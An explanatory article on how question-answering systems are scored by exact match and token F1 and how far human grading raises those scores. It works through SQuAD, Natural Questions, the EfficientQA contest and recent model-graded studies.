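# Human grading of question-answering systems and how far it moves their scores from automatic metrics

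## How are a question-answering system's answers scored?

A question-answering system replies to a question in ordinary language, such as "Whose army liberated Warsaw in 1806?", with an answer instead of a list of documents. Researchers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. The makers of a benchmark record one or more correct answers to each question, called reference answers or gold answers, and a short program counts how many of a system's answers match them. The program costs almost nothing to run and gives everyone the same result, but it only compares words, so it can mark a correct answer wrong because nobody recorded that wording. When people grade the same answers, the scores nearly always go up, by between a few and almost sixty percentage points.

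### What the system has to work from

How much an answer's wording can differ from the reference depends largely on what the system is given. In reading comprehension, the system gets a passage and copies its answer from it. The standard benchmark is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD). To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to read paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, write up to five questions on each paragraph and highlight the answers in the text. The result was 107,785 question-answer pairs. Every correct answer is a stretch of a known paragraph, which leaves little room for rewording, and Rajpurkar and colleagues counted easier evaluation among the benefits of the design.

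In open-domain question answering, the system is not given a passage and has to find its own evidence, usually by searching Wikipedia. The main benchmark began as a reading task. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) took real Google search queries of eight words or more and paired each with a Wikipedia page from the top five results. Annotators marked a long answer on the page (typically a paragraph) and, where they could find one, a short answer inside it, such as a name or a date. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) turned this into the benchmark now called NQ-open. It kept the questions with short answers, removed the Wikipedia page, and dropped any answer longer than five tokens (roughly, words) because long answers tend to look like excerpts. The test set has 3,610 questions.

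A system can also answer from memory alone. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, trained T5, a text-generating model from Google, to answer questions with no passage and no search. They compared this to a closed-book exam, and ordinary open-domain question answering to an open-book one. T5 generates its answer word by word, so the wording need not match any particular page. Newer benchmarks test chat models in the same way. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives models no context and no tools, and *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a set of memory questions meant to have a single, short, unambiguous answer, partly to make matching easier.

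Researchers still use the older question sets, and the same questions can be used in more than one of these settings. For example, *NanoKnow* (2026) reports results on SQuAD and Natural Questions with and without a supporting passage. Readers therefore need to know what text a system was given to interpret its SQuAD score.

### Where reference answers come from

A reference list contains only the answers that a few annotators marked. Each SQuAD test question has at least three answers, one from the worker who wrote the question and the others from workers who saw only the question and the paragraph. Natural Questions has five annotators for each development and test question and only one for each training question.

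Kwiatkowski and colleagues checked how much a small group could miss by giving some questions to 25 annotators each. The most extreme case was "where is blood pumped after it leaves the right ventricle", which drew 11 distinct answers, all correct. Six people marked "to the lungs", four marked "the lungs" and four marked "lungs". Another six chose more exact answers that included the valve and the arteries, and the last five thought no short answer was adequate. Most questions had less variation. Over the whole sample, the most popular short answer accounted for 64% of the short-answer annotations, and the top three for 90%. The other 10% is spread over wordings that five annotators can easily miss. The five-token limit in NQ-open excludes more wordings, including the anatomically precise answers about the ventricle.

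References can also be wrong. The four experts who wrote the annotation guidelines for Natural Questions reviewed a sample of its individual short answers and judged 51% correct, 33% correct but debatable and 16% wrong. Having five annotators per question makes the list of references more likely to include a good answer, but it doesn't remove bad ones.

### Normalisation, exact match and token F1

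Before comparing two strings, the scoring program normalises them, which means that it strips out differences that should not matter. The official SQuAD script, in the copy that Hugging Face (a company that hosts models and code) makes available, does this in four steps:

- put everything in lower case
- delete punctuation
- remove the words "a", "an" and "the"
- collapse extra spaces

Other projects have taken over the recipe unchanged, among them the retrieval toolkit PyTerrier.

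Exact match (EM) then gives an answer 1 if it is identical to a reference and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit. It ignores word order and looks at the overlap between the answer's words and the reference's words. Precision, P, is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference. Recall, R, is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the answer. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

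F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the strings share no words, F1 is 0. When a question has several references, the script scores the answer against each one and keeps the highest score. The benchmark score is the average over all questions, times 100.

*Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) uses the question about Warsaw, which comes from SQuAD, to show how this scoring can go wrong. The reference is "Napoleon's" and a system answers "Napoleon". Lower-casing both and deleting the apostrophe gives "napoleons" and "napoleon". The two strings differ, so exact match is 0. Each is a single word and the words are not the same, so P and R are both 0, and F1 is 0 as well. A wrong answer such as "Wellington" would get the same scores.

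A full sentence does not fare much better. Here are four possible answers scored by hand against the single reference "Napoleon's":

| Answer | Words after normalisation | Shared with reference | P | R | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleon's | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Napoleon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Napoleon's army liberated Warsaw in 1806 | 6 | 1 | 1/6 | 1 | 0 | 0.29 |
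| Napoleon liberated Warsaw in 1806 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

All four answers give the questioner the same information. If a second annotator had marked "Napoleon", the one-word answer "Napoleon" would score 1 on both metrics and the last sentence would get an F1 of 0.33.

The third row shows that token F1 penalises length. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) measures how much this matters on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long personal conversations. With the model held fixed, changing only the prompt that asked for the answer moved the average F1 from 18.7 to 52.9. The model gave terser answers under the better-scoring prompt, and that was enough. The paper's small example is the reference "Sweden", against which "The country is Sweden" scores 0.40. (The SQuAD script would give 0.50, because it drops "the". Scripts that all report "F1" do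 not always agree.)

F1 can also give partial credit to a wrong answer. Another SQuAD question asks what is typical of the weather in Southern California apart from many sunny days. The reference answer is "infrequent rain". The answer "rain" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, so its F1 is 0.67, more than twice the score of the correct sentence about Napoleon's army.

*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reports an "F1-Score" that is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and the share of attempted questions that it answers correctly. Unlike the F1 used to measure word overlap, this score does not compare the words in two answers.

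### What a human grader does

A human grader reads the question and the system's answer and decides whether the answer is correct. The details vary by experiment.

*NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest for compact open-domain systems in which the organisers had three people grade every answer. Each grader first worked out what the question meant, searching the web if necessary, and noted whether it was ambiguous. The grader then labelled the answer "definitely correct", "possibly correct" (right under some reading of the question) or "definitely incorrect". An answer counted as definitely correct if at least two of the three graders gave it that label. Counting "possibly correct" answers as well gives the same system a second, higher accuracy, so a human-graded score depends on which labels the experimenters count as correct.

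Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, had two graders judge, yes or no, whether an answer was correct. The graders saw only the question and the answer, and didn't know which system had produced it or whether it was a reference answer. They could use a search engine, and a third person settled their disagreements.

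Bulian and colleagues asked graders to judge answer equivalence instead. The graders saw the question, the passage, the reference and the system's answer, and judged whether the answer could replace the reference. To pass, it had to convey at least the same relevant information and add nothing misleading or excessive. Equivalence in this sense runs in one direction only, since an answer that improves on the reference passes but one that omits something important does not. Graders judging equivalence take the reference as given, whereas a grader with a search engine can accept a correct answer unrelated to the reference or reject one that agrees with a faulty reference.

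Many recent benchmarks use a language model to score answers and keep word-matching scores as a supplement. *MUDDLE* (2026), a test of reading long documents, is one example.

Human grading, in which people mark a system's answers, is different from measuring how well people answer the questions themselves, which goes by names like "human performance". For SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues took one worker's answer to each test question and scored it against the other workers' answers, as if a system had produced it. People scored 77.0 on exact match and 86.8 on F1. Most of the mismatches came from inessential words, as in "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough", so the 77.0 reflects the strictness of exact match at least as much as any failure of human reading. The 2020 contest also had people answer questions, in a separate event where teams of trivia enthusiasts played against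 the systems.

### From matches to human-graded accuracy

A simple identity connects the automatic score to the human one. Suppose that a share m of a system's answers match a reference exactly, so that m is its exact-match score written as a fraction. People look at the matching answers and accept a share p of them. They look at the rest, a share 1 − m of the total, and accept a share q. Adding up everything they accept gives

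human-graded accuracy = p·m + q·(1 − m)

Suppose half of a system's answers exactly match a reference answer (m = 0.50), and people accept 98% of those (p = 0.98) and 30% of the rest (q = 0.30). The accepted matching answers make up 0.98 × 0.50 = 0.49 of all answers, and the accepted non-matching answers make up 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15. The human-graded accuracy is therefore 64%, compared with an exact-match score of 50%.

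Subtracting m from both sides gives the grading gap, the difference between the human and the automatic score:

grading gap = q·(1 − m) − (1 − p)·m

The term q·(1 − m) is the share of answers that are false rejections, meaning correct answers that exact match marks wrong. The term (1 − p)·m is the share that are false acceptances, meaning wrong answers that it marks correct. In the example, these shares are 15 points and 1 point, so the gap is 14 points. Most false acceptances come from errors in the reference answers. For example, NQ-open lists "K'iche" as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, where Kamalloo and colleagues give "Mestizos", so exact match would mark "K'iche" correct.

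Some consequences follow directly from the algebra. The gap can never be larger than 1 − m, so a system that already matches 90% of the time has at most 10 points to gain. For such a system, with p still at 0.98, the gap turns negative once q falls below 0.18. Two systems with the same exact-match score can also end up far apart. If a second system has m = 0.50 and p = 0.98 but q = 0.60, because it writes correct answers in its own words, its human-graded accuracy is 79% and not 64%. (The identity needs a yes-or-no metric such as exact match. It does not work for token F1, which hands out fractions.)

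Experimenters often don't measure p. Kamalloo and colleagues added every answer that their graders accepted to the reference list and then ran exact match again. They removed nothing from the list, which amounts to setting p = 1, so a score could not fall. In the toy case this would overstate human-graded accuracy by only one point, but the error grows with m and with the number of bad references.

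Measuring q takes less work, since it requires only a sample of the rejected answers. Roberts and colleagues read 150 of T5's answers to Natural Questions that exact match had marked wrong. They found that 40 were correct, which puts q at about 0.27. Another 17 were answers to questions that can't be settled without knowing when they were asked or which article they referred to. Counting those as acceptable would raise q to 0.38.

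### Agreement, rankings and percentages

Cohen's kappa measures how far two graders agree beyond what chance would produce. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by 1 minus the chance agreement, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the 2020 contest, pairs of graders agreed 85.7% of the time on whether an answer was definitely correct. Chance agreement was about 50%, so kappa was 0.714. *ListQA* (2026) reports a higher raw agreement, 92.8%, between human graders and a language model, but its kappa is only 0.793 because one verdict was much more common than the other, which raised chance agreement to about 65%.

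Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same systems. It is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four systems make six pairs, so if the rankings disagree on one pair, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Because tau depends only on order, a disagreement about two systems a tenth of a point apart lowers it as much as a disagreement about two systems ten points apart.

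Authors use the percent sign for both percentage-point gains and relative gains. A rise from 50% to 64% is a gain of 14 percentage points, or a relative gain of 28%, since 14 is 28% of 50. Min and colleagues print relative gains. Under human grading, the system with the highest exact-match score went from 54.00 to 65.80, a gain of 11.8 points, which they print as +21.9%. The smallest system in the contest went from 26.78 to 32.45, a gain of only 5.7 points, which they print as +21.2%. Kamalloo and colleagues instead write "+60%" for a model that went from 12.6% to 71.4%, which is a gain of 58.8 points and a relative gain of 467%.

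## How much do scores rise when people do the grading?

Three studies between 2021 and 2023 had people grade answers that exact match had also scored. Human grading raised scores by 6 to 13 points for the systems in a 2020 contest, 13 to 59 points for twelve models on Natural Questions, and 7 to 12 points for three systems that copied their answers from SQuAD passages. There is less evidence for models from 2025 and 2026, because benchmark makers now tend to compare human grades with a model's grades and leave out exact match.

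### The EfficientQA contest

The EfficientQA contest took place at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in December 2020. It had four tracks for open-domain systems. One had no size limit, two required systems to take up less than 6 GiB and 500 MiB of disk space respectively, and the fourth was for the smallest system that could reach 25% accuracy. Min and colleagues report that 18 teams made 39 submissions. The organisers built a new test set the same way as Natural Questions, with up to five reference answers per question, and hid it from the contestants. They sent the answers of eight leading systems to human graders.

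The strict human score counts only the "definitely correct" answers, and the looser score adds the "possibly correct" ones. Some questions, such as "who won the last season of bake-off", had no fixed answer. The organisers told graders to assume that somebody could have asked these questions at any time since the web began, and to mark an answer "possibly correct" if it might have been right at the time.

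| System | Track | Exact match | Strict human score | Gap | Looser human score | Gap | Smallest q (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS UnitedQA | Unlimited | 54.00 | 65.80 | 11.8 | 78.12 | 24.1 | 26% |
| FB Hybrid | Unlimited | 53.89 | 67.38 | 13.5 | 79.88 | 26.0 | 29% |
| FB system | 6 GiB | 53.33 | 65.18 | 11.9 | 76.09 | 22.8 | 25% |
| Ousia-Tohoku Soseki | 6 GiB | 50.17 | 62.01 | 11.8 | 73.83 | 23.7 | 24% |
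| BUT R2-D2 | 6 GiB | 47.28 | 58.96 | 11.7 | 70.33 | 23.1 | 22% |
| UCLNLP-FB | 500 MiB | 33.44 | 39.40 | 6.0 | 47.37 | 13.9 | 9% |
| NAVER RDR | 500 MiB | 32.06 | 42.23 | 10.2 | 54.95 | 22.9 | 15% |
| UCLNLP-FB (29M) | Smallest | 26.78 | 32.45 | 5.7 | 41.21 | 14.4 | 8% |

The average gap is 10.3 points on the strict score and 21.4 points on the looser one.

The last column uses the identity from the previous section, in which q is the share of non-matching answers that people accept. Matching answers that people reject can only lower the gap, so q must be at least the gap divided by 1 − m, the share of answers that don't match. For MS UnitedQA, that minimum is 11.80 / 46.00, or 26%, which is close to the 27% that Roberts and colleagues found for T5. The true q for UnitedQA is somewhat higher if graders also rejected some of its matching answers, which was possible because they graded every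 answer.

The two UCLNLP-FB systems have a much lower q. They answer a new question by finding the most similar one in a large store of ready-made question-answer pairs and returning its answer, without reading passages at that point. If the stored question has a different meaning, the answer will usually be wrong, not a reworded version of the right one. That would explain why people judged so few of these systems' mismatches to be correct.

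Min and colleagues also report in their text that graders found 13% of the non-matching answers definitely correct and 17% possibly correct, but these numbers don't follow from the scores in their table. Pooled across the eight systems, the gains in the table imply that q is at least 18% on the strict score and 38% on the looser one. The table is the better guide because it gives a score for each system and those scores agree with the relative gains printed beside them.

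Ambiguous questions account for most of the gap between the two human scores. The organisers selected the questions where at least three of the five annotators had marked a short answer and no grader had reported an ambiguity. These made up 51.5% of the set. On them, UnitedQA scored 78.24 on the strict measure and 81.18 on the looser one, a gap of 3 points compared with 12 on the full set.

### Twelve models on Natural Questions

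Kamalloo and colleagues ran a similar experiment with newer models. They drew 301 questions at random from the NQ-open test set and collected answers from 12 models, for a total of 1,490 distinct question-answer pairs. Ten of the models search Wikipedia and answer from what they find. Of these, DPR copies a phrase from a passage, while most of the others use Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), which reads many passages and writes an answer word by word. The other two are InstructGPT, an instruction-following model from OpenAI, in two settings. It answered from memory, with either no examples in its prompt (zero-shot) or 64 sample questions and answers from the NQ-open training set (few-shot).

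Each grader gave a plain yes or no, so there is only one human score per model.

| Model | Exact match | Token F1 | Human-graded accuracy | Gap over exact match | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (zero-shot) | 12.6 | 27.5 | 71.4 | 58.8 | 67% |
| InstructGPT (few-shot) | 33.9 | 50.5 | 75.8 | 41.9 | 63% |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.3 | 58.8 | 12.9 | 24% |
| FiD | 47.8 | 55.4 | 64.8 | 17.0 | 33% |
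| ANCE+ & FiD | 48.2 | 55.9 | 65.8 | 17.6 | 34% |
| RocketQAv2 & FiD | 49.8 | 58.7 | 70.1 | 20.3 | 40% |
| Contriever & FiD | 46.5 | 55.9 | 66.5 | 20.0 | 37% |
| FiD-KD | 50.8 | 61.2 | 73.1 | 22.3 | 45% |
| GAR+ & FiD | 50.8 | 59.7 | 69.4 | 18.6 | 38% |
| EviGen | 51.8 | 59.5 | 67.1 | 15.3 | 32% |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 62.6 | 73.1 | 19.9 | 43% |
| R2-D2 | 52.8 | 61.4 | 71.4 | 18.6 | 39% |

(Kamalloo and colleagues print a gain of 18.2 for GAR+, but the two scores in its row differ by 18.6.)

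The ten search-based models scored 13 to 22 points higher when people graded their answers, with an average gain of 18. Token F1 closes a little under half of that gap, and its scores for these models are about 10 points below the human scores. For InstructGPT prompted without examples, token F1 is 44 points below the human score.

The two InstructGPT rows use the same underlying model, so comparing them helps separate wording from knowledge. Adding 64 examples to the prompt raised exact match by 21.3 points but human-graded accuracy by only 4.4. Most of the exact-match gain came from the model picking up the benchmark's terse style. Without examples, it tended to write long statements with extra information, which can't match a two-word reference even when they are accurate.

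Because the sample is small, small differences between neighbouring rows mean little. The usual formula for a sampled proportion gives a 95% margin of error of about 4 points either way on DPR's gap and about 6 on the largest gap. Sampling error can't explain a 59-point gap.

The graders were also authors of the paper, and outside graders would have been better. They weren't told which system had produced each answer, but they could probably sometimes tell, because a full sentence from InstructGPT is easy to distinguish from a phrase that DPR extracted from Wikipedia.

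Kamalloo and colleagues never removed a faulty reference answer, so no score could fall. This also biases the results, most of all for models whose answers often match a reference. If 10% of matching answers were in fact wrong, correcting them would lower R2-D2's score by 5.3 points and that of InstructGPT without examples by only 1.3. The method therefore inflates the scores of the older systems more than InstructGPT's, and correcting for this would barely change InstructGPT's very large gap.

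### A 23% rise and a 24-point rise

Kamalloo and colleagues write that human judgment raised scores by 23% on average in the EfficientQA contest. This is a relative gain, equal to only about 10 percentage points. They also write that human judgment raised their own models' accuracy by 24% on average, but that figure is in percentage points.

| | Average gain in points | Average relative gain |
|---|---|---|
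| EfficientQA, eight systems, strict score | 10 | 23% |
| NQ-open, all 12 models | 24 | 80% |
| NQ-open, the ten search-based models | 18 | 37% |

The gap in the second study was more than twice as large, partly because of InstructGPT. But the search-based models alone gained 18 points, compared with 10 in the contest.

More lenient grading probably explains much of the rest. Kamalloo and colleagues accepted an answer to an ambiguous question if it was right under some reading. When the question was about the next episode of a television series, for example, they counted two different air dates as correct. In the contest, such answers would often have ended up as "possibly correct" and missed the strict score. R2-D2, a system from Brno University of Technology, appears in both studies and makes a rough comparison possible. In the contest it gained 11.7 points on the strict score and 23.1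 on the looser one. With Kamalloo and colleagues' yes-or-no grading it gained 18.6, which is in between. (The questions differed, and the contest version had to fit into 6 GiB, so the comparison is only approximate.)

### Answer equivalence on SQuAD

In Bulian and colleagues' study of reading comprehension, graders judged answer equivalence, the one-way relation described in the previous section. One SQuAD example shows why the direction matters. The question asks which acquired condition causes immunodeficiency in humans, and the reference is "HIV/AIDS". Raters accepted an answer that added the use of immunosuppressive medication, because the addition was relevant and true. If the longer answer were the reference, "HIV/AIDS" would leave out a cause and should fail.

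Each rater compared the reference (the first answer) with the system's answer (the second) by answering up to four yes-or-no questions:

1. Is the second answer completely different?
2. Would it give the person asking at least the same information, with nothing important left out and nothing misleading or superfluous added?
3. Does it remove important information?
4. Does it add misleading or excessive information?

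The rating ends with a fail if the rater says yes to question 1, or with a pass if the rater says yes to question 2. Raters who say no to both go on to questions 3 and 4, which record what was wrong with the answer. Bulian and colleagues first tried a shorter question 2, which asked only whether the second answer could be used in place of the first, but they replaced it with the longer wording because raters often misunderstood it.

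The researchers applied the procedure to three systems on the SQuAD development set: BiDAF from 2016, XLNet from 2019 and Luke from 2020. XLNet and Luke held the top two places on the SQuAD leaderboard when the paper was written. The researchers set aside answers that matched a reference as correct. Raters compared the remaining 4,369 distinct answers with every available reference, in 14,170 separate ratings.

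| System | Exact match | Token F1 | Human | Gap over exact match | Gap over F1 | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 71.62 | 80.79 | 83.25 | 11.6 | 2.5 | 41% |
| XLNet | 88.60 | 94.15 | 96.67 | 8.1 | 2.5 | 71% |
| Luke | 89.76 | 94.99 | 96.76 | 7.0 | 1.8 | 68% |

The values of q in the table come from the gaps. Bulian and colleagues' own count of accepted answers gives slightly lower figures: 40% for BiDAF, 66% for XLNet and 67% for Luke.

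These scores could not fall either, because nobody re-graded the matching answers. But these raters assumed the reference was correct, which lowers the human score a little compared with what graders using a search engine might have given.

On SQuAD, token F1 is within 2.5 points of the human score for all three systems, a much smaller gap than on Natural Questions. The gap is small partly because SQuAD's development questions have three reference answers on average. When Bulian and colleagues scored the same answers from Luke against a single reference per question, F1 fell from 94.99 to 87.30. That would widen the gap to the human score in the table from 1.8 points to 9.5.

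### Why copied phrases gain so little

For both Luke and InstructGPT without examples, people accepted about two-thirds of the answers that exact match rejected (q). But exact match rejected only 10% of Luke's answers, compared with 87% of InstructGPT's. Accepting two-thirds of those answers adds about 7 points for Luke and 58 for InstructGPT, close to the gaps in the two tables. Free-form answers therefore gain more from human grading than copied phrases do mainly because they fail to match more often.

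Copying keeps that number low because the system and the annotators choose from the same sentences, so a correct answer can only vary in where it starts and stops. Several annotators answered each SQuAD question, and their answers cover many of the possible boundaries. The systems also learned how long an answer usually is from training on thousands of SQuAD answers. InstructGPT had none of these advantages when it answered without examples.

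A system's accuracy also affects the gap, in two opposing ways. A strong system gives few plainly wrong answers, so a larger share of its mismatches are good answers in other words. That is why q is 68% for Luke and 41% for BiDAF. But a strong extractive system also has fewer mismatches. BiDAF has the larger gap because 28% of its answers failed to match, nearly three times Luke's share.

The gap between exact-match and graded scores can be large even when models are given the passage. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave eight open-weight language models about 1,000 questions from each of four reading-comprehension benchmarks, along with the passages. They asked the models to reason step by step, and many of the answers came out as sentences. For a question about how many field goals a team made, the reference answer was "2" and one model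 wrote "Two field goals between 25 and 40 yards were made". On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one place, Mixtral 8x7B scored 7.1 by exact match and 84.6 when another model, Qwen 2.5 72B, graded its answers. The smallest gap in their results was 15.9 points.

These scores are model-graded, so they are weaker evidence than the human-graded ones. Ho and colleagues checked the grader against human labels on 1,288 answers and found an average correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.22 for exact match. Even if the grader was generous, a passage-based benchmark can show a gap as large as InstructGPT's when the model writes its own sentences instead of copying.

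### Models from 2025 and 2026

The largest recent measurement comes from *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), for which 167 volunteers wrote 6,191 riddles about their own cultures in 51 languages. Each riddle has a single answer, typically one to four words long. In one German riddle, the solver must name the German 9/11. The reference answer is "Schicksalstag", the "day of fate" on 9 November. The answer "Schicksalstag der Deutschen" ("the Germans' day of fate") fails exact match, but a native speaker accepted it.

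The researchers tested 28 model configurations, which produced 170,520 responses. Simple rules scored exact matches, empty outputs and admissions of not knowing. Native speakers then labelled the most frequent remaining answers to each riddle, and these labels covered 59% of all responses. Two language models graded most of the rest, and a grade counted only if both models gave it.

Exact match missed about 47% of the responses that counted as correct after review. For 27 of the 28 configurations, accuracy rose by 64% to 166% relative to exact match. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, reached 79.4% after review. A relative gain of at least 64% puts its exact-match score no higher than about 48%, so it gained at least 31 points. Relative gains were generally larger for weaker models, but gains in points were not, since a model that reaches only 10% after review can't have gained more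 than 10 points.

Some of that rise came from the two model graders. Without them, 132,940 responses remain across all models, each scored by rules or native speakers. Of these, 28,049 (21.1%) were correct under exact match. Native speakers accepted another 21,357, or about 20% of the responses that did not match, which raised the overall score by 16.1 percentage points. This figure combines strong and very weak models, and the responses are not a random sample because the native speakers graded the most common answers first.

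The riddles differ from Natural Questions in ways that probably widen the gap. Each riddle has one reference answer, while a question in Natural Questions has up to five. The exact-match rule ignores capital letters but does not apply the full SQuAD normalisation, so an extra article or full stop can make a correct answer count as wrong. A riddle's clues may also fit an answer its writer never considered. Even so, exact match rejects a large part of the correct answers that frontier models in 2026 give when answering briefly from memory, much as it did for InstructGPT with examples in its prompt.

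Recent models show a smaller gap when they have a passage to copy from. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) used 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD in which the passage does not answer some of the questions and the right response is to abstain. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.21 by exact match and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.66. After a model grader compared the non-matching answers with the references, the scores rose to 92.81 and 91.67. These gaps of 7.6 and 5.0 points are about the same as those Bulian and colleagues found for XLNet and Luke.

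The likeness is partly an effect of the abstentions, however. The grader could add credit only on the 4,990 questions that have an answer in the passage. On those alone, the rise works out at about 15 points for Claude and 10 for Gemini. A general-purpose model that has not trained on SQuAD's answer style evidently strays from it more often than Luke did. (The grader also gave partial credit, and no people graded these answers.)

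Training a model on the expected answer style can remove many of the mismatches without changing the metric. Sekharan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, and raised its exact-match score from 56.88 to 90.94. Part of that gain must come from better decisions about when to abstain rather than from wording.

None of these studies sets exact match beside human grades for ordinary factual questions, as Kamalloo and colleagues did in 2023. The recent work that does use human graders on factual questions mostly compares them with a model grader. There the difference is far smaller, and it can go either way:

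| Benchmark and model | Model-graded score | Human-graded score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ListQA*, GPT-5.4 | 32.8 | 34.9 | +2.1 |
| *CUS-QA*, Llama 3.3 70B, Czech facts in Czech | 57.4 | 58.7 | +1.3 |
| *CUS-QA*, Llama 3.3 70B, Ukrainian facts in English | 54.3 | 47.8 | −6.5 |
| *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Kimi-K3 | 45.8 | 44.5 | −1.4 |
| *Blind Men and the Elephant*, GPT-5.6-Sol | 38.8 | 36.8 | −2.0 |
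| *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.9 | 40.4 | −1.5 |
| *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.1 | 35.2 | −0.9 |

The *ListQA* scores are F1 values over the items in a list, with the grader deciding which items are right. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests recall of obscure facts, and three graduate students graded the answers. Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025), in *CUS-QA*, asked about facts that are well known in Czechia, Slovakia or Ukraine but not elsewhere. (Their main results repeat the Czech model-graded scores in the Ukrainian rows, so the 54.3 comes from their comparison across languages.)

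Human grading can raise or lower a model grader's scores because the model makes mistakes in both directions. Exact match rarely accepts a wrong answer but rejects many correct rewordings, so human grading mostly raises its scores. A model grader accepts most of those rewordings, but also some wrong answers. The same happens with questions about images. In *VisualNeedle* (2026), a test of finding small details in crowded scenes, the automatic procedure tried exact match first, then used Gemini 3.1 Pro to check the answers that failed. When people audited six runs, the score fell in five and stayed the same in the other. The main run's score fell by 3.0 points.

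The graders' instructions can matter as much as the choice between a person and a model. Libovický and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if two native speakers accepted it, but they allowed minor false details. By that standard, Llama 3.3 70B answered 58.7% of the Czech questions correctly. The figure was 53.4% when answers also had to be entirely true, relevant and coherent.

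## Which correct answers do word-matching metrics reject?

About half of the correct answers that exact match rejects on Natural Questions are rewordings of a reference answer. Most of the rest also differ in content. The question may have a long list of correct answers, not specify how precise the answer should be, or have more than one reading. Sometimes the reference answer is wrong. Better string comparison can help with reworded answers, but not with correct answers that are missing from the references.

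### The causes of 493 false rejections

Kamalloo and colleagues sorted the 493 false rejections from their NQ-open experiment by cause. Each was a distinct question-answer pair that people accepted and exact match rejected.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning in other words | 50.3% | "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and "B. R. Ambedkar" |
| List questions | 20.6% | "The United States Postal Service" as an example of a government monopoly, missing from the references |
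| Different granularity | 15.0% | "1960" and "July 4, 1960" for the date of the 50th star on the US flag |
| Ambiguous question or wrong reference | 14% | "February 26, 2018" and "May 07, 2018" for the next episode of *iZombie* |

The largest class covers several kinds of rewording. In 11.4% of all false rejections, the answer has a few extra or missing words that change nothing, as in "citizens" and "ordinary citizens". In another 10.1%, the reference appears inside a longer statement, such as "1995" in "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995". Different forms of a name make up 9.3%. The rest of the class, 19.5%, includes synonyms ("a virtual reality simulator" and "a virtual reality world"), looser paraphrases and differences in punctuation.

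Punctuation can cause a mismatch even though the scoring program removes it. Deleting the hyphen turns "s-block" into "sblock", which still doesn't match "s block".

List questions have more correct answers than the reference answers include. NQ-open gives six reference answers for strict nature reserves in the Philippines, but the country has others, so a system can name a real reserve and get no credit. Kamalloo and colleagues put open-ended questions and two-part questions in the same class. One two-part question asks when the Canadian Pacific Railway was started and finished. The reference answer is "between 1881 and 1885", and the answer "Started in 1881 and finished in 1885" is marked wrong.

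Correct answers that differ in precision may have no words in common. "Camping World Stadium" and "Orlando, Florida" are both good answers to the question of where the Citrus Bowl takes place, and Kamalloo and colleagues' graders could accept either. Graders judging answer equivalence could accept "July 4, 1960" in place of "1960", but not "1960" in place of "July 4, 1960", because it leaves out the day.

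(Kamalloo and colleagues also define a class for numbers that are equal or nearly equal, such as "about 3.99 degrees" and "3.97 degrees". They give no share for it in their text, and the other shares already add up to 99.9%.)

Min and colleagues, who organised the EfficientQA contest, did a similar but smaller analysis of 50 questions on which graders had judged at least one non-matching answer definitely correct. On 60% of these questions, an answer meant the same as the reference answer, as with "about 930 BCE" and "around 930 BCE". Ambiguous references to people or events accounted for 20%, granularity for 14%, open-ended questions for 6% and wrong reference answers for 2%. The total is over 100% because different systems' answers to one question could fall into different classes. With 50 questions, the margin of error on the 60% is about 14 points either way, so it is consistent with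 Kamalloo and colleagues' 50.3%.

Answers that the contest's graders judged only possibly correct failed to match the reference answer for a different mix of reasons. Just 22% of these questions had an answer that meant the same as the reference answer. Another 20% referred ambiguously to a person or event, 20% didn't make clear what type of answer the questioner wanted (an episode's title or its air date, for example), and 18% had an answer that changed over time.

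The mix of correct answers that get rejected also depends on how a system writes. In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, Adlakha and colleagues (2023) gave Wikipedia passages to four instruction-following models (Flan-T5, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2). Graduate students graded 1,200 of the answers. Among the correct ones, 448 had a token F1 of 0.3 or less, and 61% of those were simply more elaborate than the reference. For example, when asked for the theatre where a composer is a resident artist, Alpaca named it in a 24-word sentence, while the reference was "Ars Nova Theater". The next largest group, at 11%, was answers to open-ended questions.

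### Faults in the metric, the references and the question

These causes fall into three groups. The metric may not detect that two wordings are equivalent, as with Ambedkar's name. The reference list may be incomplete or wrong. For example, NQ-open lists "Peking" as a former name of Beijing but not "Jicheng", which is also correct. Or the question may have several right answers, so even careful annotators will probably omit some from a short list.

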